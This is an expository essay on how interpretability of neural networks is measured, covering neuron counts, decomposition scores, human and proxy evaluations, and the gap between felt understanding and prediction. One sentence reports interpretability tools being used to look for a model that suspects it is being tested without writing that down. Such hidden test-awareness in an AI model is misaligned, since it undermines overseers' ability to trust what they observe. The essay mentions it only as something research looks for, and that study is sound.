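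Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for another can have two poles with a single meaning each. Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to change the score in the French and law example. Neuron 1 is positive for French and negative for law, so each of its poles has a single meaning. Neuron 2 is never negative, and its positive pole is mixed. Two of the three poles in use therefore have a single meaning, though neither neuron does.

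Cammarata counts a pole's jobs by what the texts that activate it have in common. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job that has branched out, but someone who saw only the first and last stages might count two. The count also depends on how many weak activations the analyst includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on texts about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds and on what counts as "one thing", and advises against treating them as precise.

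Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They do so because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". It has two jobs when counted by topic but only one when counted by output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

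Tigges and colleagues count in a third way, by tracing which parts of the network drive a neuron in each context and which parts use its output, and then grouping similar contexts into modes. Most neurons in the model they studied had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

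All three counts suggest that neurons are more orderly than researchers had thought. But they would support the single-quantity view only if they also ranked a set of networks in the same order, and they might not, because the same neuron could fall into a different class under each count.

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right parts to analyse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as contributing to several features at once. They add that even perfect features would not make a network's weights easy to read, because features that share a small number of dimensions can have strong connections that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models pack extra concepts into the residual stream but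 not into their neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the best decomposition would use neurons in the MLP layers and learned directions in the residual stream.

### Scoring a network by its best decomposition

A defender who would score a network by its best possible explanation can do the same with decompositions:

I(M) = max S(M, D), where D ranges over 𝒟

D is a decomposition, 𝒟 is the set of allowed decompositions, and S is the score. If 𝒟 includes every rotation, the two equivalent networks in the French and law example both score 100 percent. The random initialization of an SAE also no longer matters. S still depends on the audience and the question, but once these are fixed, the definition makes interpretability a property of the network again.

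However, nobody can search all of 𝒟 except in tiny networks, so the best decomposition found gives only a lower bound on a network's interpretability. If the best known decomposition scores 0.6 for network A and 0.5 for network B, A is not necessarily more interpretable, because B may have an undiscovered decomposition that scores 0.7. To rank A above B, researchers would have to show that no decomposition of B reaches 0.6. Comparing networks of different sizes is especially difficult because a larger network has more possible decompositions, and the same search effort covers a smaller share of them.

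The score also depends on what 𝒟 contains, and if it contains too much, almost every network gets a perfect score. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed this for explanations that match the steps of an algorithm to a network's internal states. The usual test replaces part of the network's state with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the right part, researchers train an alignment map, which describes the activity in new coordinates. The 45-degree rotation is a simple example.

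Sutter and colleagues proved that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, then for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that performs it, some map makes them match perfectly. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
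- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If each input produces a distinct state in the network, a complex enough map can in effect recover the input, compute the algorithm itself, and select a state that leads to the required output. The match then reveals little about how the network does the task.

Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not cover. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights perfectly, even on examples not used to train the maps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only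 in the fully trained model.

As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the network to the algorithm, so one could report how well each network matches the algorithm at each level of map complexity. But which of two networks ranks as more interpretable may depend on how complex the map is allowed to be, just as it can depend on how closely a decision tree has to match the networks. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit on complexity.

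### Which limits are principled

The best reasons for limiting 𝒟 come from the network's own operations. The fixed function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to allow neurons. The next layer takes weighted sums of activity, so it can use information stored along any direction in one step, which is a reason to allow any direction. A complex non-linear map may extract information in a form that the network never uses.

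It is unclear whether networks always represent causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. It also notes that neuroscientists have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive.

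Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only strengthen that concept. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to have such effects, so they may play no part in the model's ordinary operation, but they show that a direction need not have a single meaning.

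Another possible limit comes from testing maps on random networks. If a class of maps finds an algorithm as easily in a random network as in a trained one, its success is no evidence of what the trained network learned. This test rules out the most powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues tried, but it leaves many other classes and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The network's design also does not determine how many features a dictionary should have, how accurate the reconstruction should be, or whether Einstein is one concept or six. People decide these to suit a reader or a task. Someone screening messages for any mention of chemistry may want one broad feature, while someone looking for a particular poison needs a feature for that substance. The best decomposition may differ between them, so a limit chosen to suit a reader or a task gives I(M; c) rather than I(M).

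### What depends on the network and what depends on the analyst

Once researchers have fixed 𝒟 and S, which decompositions score well is a fact about the network. For example, either some dictionary of 1,000 features reconstructs 95 percent of the variance in a layer's activity or none does, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on that layer. If several dictionaries do, that is also a fact about the network, but which one a researcher reports depends on the random initialization, the dictionary size and the length of the search.

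Researchers have to keep the method the same to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the networks. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The seemingly comparable figure for 2026 is 90 percent, but the model, tools and counting method had all changed, so the increase does not show that newer networks are more interpretable.

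Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 gives a better comparison. The network still had messy late layers when retrained with its original design. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Developers can also train a network so that chosen neurons represent chosen concepts. These networks differ in how interpretable their neurons are. But the original InceptionV1 might still have a clean description in other directions, like the one the rotation revealed for French and law, and no score for its neurons can rule that out.

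## Application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally grounded evaluation

Most scores for neurons and SAE features come from a computer, and no person has to do anything with the explanations. Such scoring is one of the three kinds of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with the people who will use them, on the real task.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with people, often laypeople, on a simplified task.
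- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses a formal proxy, such as the length of an explanation, and no human subjects.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three networks, A, B and C, that read 40 items from a patient's record and flag likely pneumonia. They are equally accurate, and each flags 30 percent of patients. For each patient, the same explanation method lists the items that most influenced the network's output. The hospital could evaluate the networks in all three ways.

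### Real users on the real task

In an application-grounded evaluation, the hospital's own doctors would diagnose patients with the help of a network's flags and lists, and researchers would count the correct diagnoses. This fixes the whole context: the doctors, the purpose of treating patients, the question of whether this patient has pneumonia, the explanation method and the few minutes available. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include in this category experiments in which experts do a shorter or partial version of the task, because more experts will agree to take part.

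The number of correct diagnoses means little without a baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. Here, a senior doctor could write a short note on each patient for a colleague. The study also needs a comparison with doctors who see only the network's output, as Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They criticise a study that tested five anaesthetists with both a model's predictions and explanations, and with neither. The anaesthetists did better with both, but the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

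Suppose the doctors diagnose 84 percent of patients correctly with the flag alone, 89 percent with the flag and C's lists, and 91 percent with the flag and a colleague's note. The lists then improve accuracy by five percentage points, compared with seven for the human explanation.

Such experiments are expensive because they use experts' time, and small departures from the real task can change the result. In one earlier study, three analysts checked online purchases for fraud, and explanations appeared to make them more accurate. But half the purchases were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts for a more realistic version. They used the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, weighted mistakes by their cost to the merchant, and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They found no evidence that the explanations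 improved decisions. An application-grounded result therefore supports a claim about particular users doing a particular task.

### People on a simplified task

Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper because laypeople can take part. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to work through small models by hand. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three simplified tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output, and working out what would have to change to get a different output. In a prediction task, participants are right if they match the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

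At the hospital, laypeople could study 20 earlier patients, with the network's output and list for each, and then predict its output for new patients. This test fixes the question, the explanation method and the time. But it changes the audience from doctors to laypeople, and it leaves out the purpose, because the laypeople don't have to treat anyone. Their accuracy can be compared with that of people who predict without the lists, and with guessing. Always guessing "no flag" will be right 70 percent of the time.

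A good result shows that people like the participants can use the lists to predict the network's output, but not that doctors would make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think human-grounded tests are best for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time.

### Formal proxies without people

The standard proxies are size and sparsity. Size may be the number of inputs in an explanation, nodes in a decision tree or operations in a calculation. Sparsity is often just another count, but it can also measure how far a few inputs dominate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, use the ratio

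Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²)

where φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The ratio is 1 if a single input makes the whole contribution and 3 if nine inputs contribute equally, so a lower ratio means a sparser explanation. The ratio and the count can disagree. Three equal contributions give a ratio of about 1.73, while one contribution of 10 and eight of 0.5 give about 1.39. The explanation with nine inputs is therefore sparser than the one with three.

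Other proxies measure, for example, whether an explanation is faithful to the network or stays the same when the input changes slightly. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use "functionally grounded" for faithfulness alone, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's term covers any formal proxy. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas researchers use. They define the compactness of an explanation by the mental effort it requires, but found that the formulas for it measure size.

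A functionally grounded evaluation specifies the explanation method and the inputs, but not the audience, the purpose or the time. It requires only computing time, so researchers can apply it to thousands of networks. They usually compare the score with that of another network or method, scored in the same way. Some scores, such as those for SAE labels, also require comparison with a network with random weights. If one network or method produces shorter lists than another, the result supports only the claim that its lists are shorter.

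Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate for classes of models already validated with people. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

### How the results can conflict

Suppose the hospital runs all three evaluations, with enough people and patients to rule out chance, and gets these results:

| | Average inputs per list | Laypeople's correct predictions | Doctors' correct diagnoses with flag and list |
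|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 71% | 84% |
| Network B | 6 | 88% | 85% |
| Network C | 9 | 76% | 89% |

A has the shortest lists, laypeople predict B best, and doctors benefit most from C's explanations. These results can all be correct. A uses few inputs but combines them in a complicated way. For example, fast breathing raises its score for patients with a fever and lowers it for the rest. The lists don't show this, so laypeople who use them predict A barely better than by guessing, and doctors do no better with them than with the flag alone.

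In B, each input always pushes the score in the same direction, which laypeople soon learn. But two of the most influential inputs are the patient's ward and the number of tests ordered, which don't help a doctor much in judging whether the flag is right. C's lists are too long for laypeople to keep track of, but a doctor who sees swollen ankles and heart medication on the list may realise that the patient is breathless because of heart failure and that the flag is probably wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know.

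### The chain of validation

Researchers can't assume that the three kinds of evaluation always rank networks in the same order, so they can't simply use the one that takes the fewest resources. They need human tests to support a proxy, and tests on the real task to support a simplified one. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it essential that the three kinds inform each other.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether proxies such as an explanation's size predict how well people can use it. Participants used sets of rules to answer questions about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each new concept added about six seconds. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy. Size therefore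 partly predicts how long these tasks take, but a count of lines alone would miss most of the time that a new concept adds.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a simplified task with a real one. A simulated AI system judged whether meals were high in fat and explained its answers with either pictures of similar meals or a list of ingredients. People who predicted the system's answer were right 64 percent of the time with either explanation. Other people judged the meals themselves with the system's help. When its advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with similar meals but only 48 percent with ingredients, a difference that had not shown up in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the system, but can ignore it when making their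 own decision.

Two measures can each correlate fairly strongly with a third and still be uncorrelated with each other. Suppose that, across many networks, shorter explanations correlate at 0.7 with better predictions by laypeople, which in turn correlate at 0.7 with a larger benefit to doctors. The correlation between shorter explanations and the benefit to doctors could then be anything from −0.02 to 1. Researchers who want to use length as a proxy for usefulness to doctors should therefore test that relationship directly, at least on some networks.

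Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly recommend that researchers test whether sparsity or stability is valuable for each task, instead of assuming that these properties are always desirable. In fraud detection, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that neither sparsity nor faithfulness predicted how clear people found an explanation.

Researchers seldom test any of these links. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 128 reported a human study. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 percent of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The percentages differ partly because the first search was much broader.

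For some uses, researchers can't test an explanation directly because there is no independent record of the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The paper instead evaluates explanations of behaviour that researchers can check by changing the prompt, and acknowledges that this proxy is only as good as its overlap with the questions people want to answer.

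### Using a proxy on new kinds and sizes of network

A proxy validated on one group of models may not work for others. Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations a model performs predicts how well people can work out its output, both for a given input and after a small change to that input. They used decision trees, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and neural networks with a hidden layer of three neurons. People were clearly less accurate on decision trees with more operations, but there was no clear pattern for the other two types of model. People had trouble with the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations, but the study had no other models of that size, so it couldn't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model.

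The number of operations a model performs originally stood for people's ability to do its calculation by hand. A language model with ten billion parameters typically performs about 20 billion operations for each token, too many to do by hand. Researchers can count them and report that a model ten times larger is less interpretable, but an experiment on three hidden neurons provides no evidence about which of two large models is easier to study with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

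A proxy can also fail on a new kind of network because the units of explanation change. Suppose the hospital had shown that doctors work best with lists of about five items from a patient's record. If it then bought a network for reading chest X-rays, an explanation consisting of five isolated pixels would get the same score for size, but a doctor could learn almost nothing from it. The hospital would have to validate the proxy again with the new explanations.

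### Language models in place of people

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human subjects for tasks such as predicting a network's output from an explanation. These tests use the tasks of human-grounded evaluation but involve no people, so the language model's accuracy is another proxy that needs its own validation against people. If the intended user is itself an AI system, such as an automated auditor, testing that system on its real task needs no such validation, because it isn't replacing a person.

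Madsen and colleagues warn that simulated users give overly optimistic results, but this need not change how explanations rank. If people score 80 percent with one explanation and 70 percent with another, a language model that scores 15 points higher with both will still rank the explanations correctly. If it scores 5 points higher with the first and 17 points higher with the second, it will reverse the ranking. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) shows that the ranking stays the same if the difference between the model's two errors is smaller than the gap between the two human scores.

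Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models adapted versions of five studies that had used human subjects to compare explanations. The average rank correlation between the models' results and the humans' was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in a study of teaching but had a correlation of −0.5 in one where people used explanations to improve a model.

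The average is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three items has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The studies also compared types of explanation, not networks, so they don't show that language models can judge which network is more interpretable. Kenny and colleagues intend the method to complement tests with people, not replace them.

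### Matching the claim to the evaluation

The developers of A, B and C could each announce that "our network is more interpretable" and cite one of the hospital's evaluations. Doshi-Velez and Kim have a rule for such cases: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." Applied to fuller versions of the three announcements, it gives different results:

- **"Our network is more interpretable because its explanations use fewer inputs."** A's developers have shown only that its lists are shorter. To call A more interpretable, they would need evidence that shorter lists help a stated group of people with networks like these, and the hospital's other results point the other way.
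- **"Our network is more interpretable because people can predict its output."** B's developers can make this claim if they specify that the people were laypeople who had studied 20 examples with lists of influential inputs. They cannot extend it to doctors or to diagnosis.
- **"Our network is more interpretable because its explanations help doctors."** C's developers can say that its lists helped this hospital's doctors diagnose pneumonia more accurately than the flag alone, and more than the lists from A and B did. They have no evidence about a regulator checking for discrimination or an engineer looking for a fault.

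## Feeling that one understands versus being able to predict the network

The hospital would have spent less money asking laypeople whether they understood a network than testing whether they could predict it. Many studies of explanations do ask this, so they measure felt understanding (a person's own sense or rating of having understood) rather than predictive success (the person's measured accuracy in predicting what the network will do). Research in psychology gives a reason to doubt that the two are correlated, as they would need to be for researchers to use ratings as a proxy for accuracy.

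### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of how well people think they understand everyday objects such as zips and can openers. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

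People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people who can name the main parts of a system tend to think they know how it works. The risk of this mistake is particularly high with neural networks because many explanations of them are lists of named inputs or labelled features.

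A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding is only a rough measure of what they failed to understand. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that these ratings also fall after people try to explain an unrelated phenomenon. Some of the fall may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

### The illusion in explanations of AI

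Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used explanations of an AI system. The system's 100 decision trees voted on whether a borrower would default, using seven facts about each loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests in which the colour of each cell showed how much one fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online without one.

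The participants explored the table, explained in writing how the system worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw the correct answers. They rated their understanding after each stage. A rating of 4 out of 7 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how these interacted.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
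|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

With a moderator, ratings fell after people wrote their accounts, as in the original experiments. Online, neither writing an account nor answering the questions made a clear difference to ratings, which fell only when people saw their results. The online participants spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for those with a moderator.

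People had learned only a little about the system. The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group got 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9 (6/5 + 2/3), since six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three.

The online result is weaker evidence of an illusion than the moderated one, since anyone who learns that they got three out of eight right has a good reason to lower their rating. It still shows that most people didn't notice the gaps in their understanding until someone marked their answers. The explanations raised the online ratings from 4.33 to 4.75, but Chromik and colleagues did not test predictions before showing the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved predictions too.

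### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers have two main ways to test how well people can predict a network's output. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the network's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both tests on small classifiers. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, such as census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, with 2,166 responses.

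Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** approximates the network near one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the words or variables with the largest weights.
- **Anchor** gives a rule that almost always leads to the same output when it applies.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of edits that changes the output.
- **Prototype** uses a network that classifies inputs by their similarity to learned examples, and shows the most similar example.
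- **Composite** combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made predictions for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for edited inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

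The design ruled out several ways of scoring well without understanding the network. The explanations never concerned the test inputs, so students could not read the answers off them. Students also had to answer every question, even when an explanation did not apply. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50 percent.

The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to accuracy, with 95 percent margins of error. The "text" and "tabular" columns include both kinds of test, and the "forward" and "counterfactual" columns include both kinds of data, so each response counts twice.

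| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

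Only the two effects in bold are distinguishable from zero. LIME helped with tabular data, and prototypes helped with counterfactual tests. But with 20 comparisons, we should expect about one to pass this threshold by chance even if none of the explanations worked. Also, no group studied the examples a second time without explanations, so part of any gain may come from practice.

The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. Anchor, for example, could have added more than 13 points on tabular data or taken away more than 3.

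One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can help. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment". An edited version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Five of the six students who had LIME or prototype explanations predicted this correctly, compared with three of six before.

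In another review, the edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and "human events" to "devoid events", and the output changed to negative. LIME had given small weights to all the words it listed, so students had no reason to expect this. Anchor's rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the edited version. After seeing the explanations, students made only 7 correct predictions out of 13.

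### Do ratings track predictive success?

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, although they had no clear effect on accuracy.

In the counterfactual test, the researchers could check whether students were more likely to be right about an item when they rated its explanation higher. On the text task, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. On the tabular task, the interval was −2.6 to 5.3 points.

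These intervals include zero, but they don't rule out a link, as Hase and Bansal themselves say. If the true figure were 5.2 points per step, an explanation rated 7 would go with accuracy about 30 points higher than one rated 1, and ratings would be very informative. At −2.9 points per step, an explanation rated 7 would go with accuracy about 17 points lower than one rated 1.

A later experiment with language models found a correlation much closer to zero. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions and collected the models' explanations of their answers. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no.

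Chen and colleagues measured how often people could correctly infer a model's answers to related questions from each explanation. On yes-or-no questions, people were right about 80 percent of the time. The correlation between correct inference and ratings of the explanations' plausibility was only 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters probably doesn't fully explain the low figure. However, people were rating the explanation's facts and logic, which is not quite the same as rating how well they understood the model.

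Ratings can also depend on the task. In experiments on high-fat meals by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to predict the AI system's answers preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. People who judged the meals themselves, with the system's help, preferred and trusted lists of ingredients, yet they were better at noticing the system's mistakes when they saw similar meals. A researcher who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that left people more likely to accept bad advice.

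Interviews may not solve this problem. Buçinca and colleagues also asked people to think aloud as they made decisions, and found that this could make them put in more effort.

Researchers still measure understanding with ratings alone. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained the decisions of AI systems, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the written explanations, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

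The study did not test whether people could predict the models' outputs or had understood the charts correctly. The written explanations may well have helped, since they told people what the colours and axes meant, but some also gave people other reasons for confidence. For example, the text for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That is a reason to trust the system, but it does not help anyone understand how the system finds faults.

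Truss and colleagues accept that the explanations may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Someone who thinks interpretability is a single quantity could agree that ratings measure it poorly and propose measuring how well people can predict the network instead.

### Predicting without understanding

Predicting what a network will do is a better test of understanding than feeling that one understands it, because confidence alone does not make predictions more accurate. But people can predict a network without understanding it. Someone with a table of a network's answers to 1,000 exam questions can predict those answers by looking them up. Testing people on new questions makes the table useless, but someone with a copy of the network could still predict its answers by running it.

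Predictions that assume the network is right are harder to rule out. Suppose an examiner knows every answer to an exam but nothing about the two networks that take it, and predicts that both will answer every question correctly. If network A gets 70 percent of the questions right and network B gets 95 percent, the examiner's predictions will be right at those same rates. B will look more interpretable than A only because it is better at the exam.

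Hase and Bansal's solution, to use equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, would give the examiner 50 percent for both networks. It can also change which network ranks higher among people who do know something about them. Suppose two other networks, C and D, are both right 95 percent of the time, and people predict them this well:

| | When the network is right | When the network is wrong | On ordinary questions | On a balanced test |
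|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 98% | 20% | 94.1% | 59% |
| Network D | 80% | 60% | 79.0% | 70% |

People predict C better in ordinary use but anticipate D's mistakes better. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs would show both facts, whereas either total hides one of them.

Balancing is also not enough when language models replace human subjects, because the models may not use the explanations at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four small language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that inferred a person's profession from a short biography.

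The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets even without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a language model also had to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably some texts misled both in the same way.

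Adding explanations helped three of the four language models only slightly, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models had more trouble solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues suggest that language models mostly do the classification task themselves instead of predicting what the classifier will do. They add that their results do not rule out that the models used the explanations.

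One remedy is to replace the names of the categories with labels such as "Class_0", so that a language model has to learn what each label means. But explanations can then score well by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that deliberately gave no information about how the classifier worked and only named the predicted category, for example "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based explanation. They recommend using it as a baseline and including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test. A study should also report how well the language model does with no explanation.

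People can take the same shortcuts. A radiologist asked to predict the output of a network that reads X-rays may simply diagnose the patient, and a blurred image may cause errors in both the radiologist's diagnosis and the network's. Studies with people therefore also need a comparison group that sees no explanations.

### Understanding without predicting

It is also possible to understand a system and be unable to predict it. A simple example from mathematics starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

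xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The system x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. A small error in the starting value roughly doubles with each step on average, so an error of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole range after about 30 steps. Measuring the starting value to nine decimal places is therefore not enough to predict the fortieth value. But someone who understands the rule knows that the values will never leave the range from 0 to 1, and that starting at 0.7 instead of 0.3 makes no difference after the first step, because both give 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. They would pass a counterfactual test about that change in starting value, even though they would fail a forward test on the fortieth value.

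Something similar can happen with neural networks. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that label hotel reviews as real or fake, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants guessed each classifier's output and then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. In the training rounds, they could see the effect of each edit immediately, and some groups also saw explanations. Nobody saw explanations in the test rounds.

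None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. But one of them made a large difference to the editing. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate it, and showed people which words had the largest weights in the imitation:

| BERT classifier | Correct guesses | Outputs reversed by editing | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
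| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| Words from the linear imitation | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The editing figures come from the test rounds, so people had learned something they could use without seeing the explanation. They knew some of the words that pushed the classifier towards "real" or "fake", but not how all the words in a review combined. Someone who measured only forward simulation would conclude that the explanation had taught people nothing.

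The other classifier was a linear model with a weight for each word. Participants guessed its outputs correctly only 53.1 percent of the time without explanations and 54.5 percent when the training rounds showed its actual weights. The difference from BERT is small enough to be chance, but the linear model had no visible advantage, even though most people would call it more interpretable. This is probably because it had far too many weights for anyone to add up in their head.

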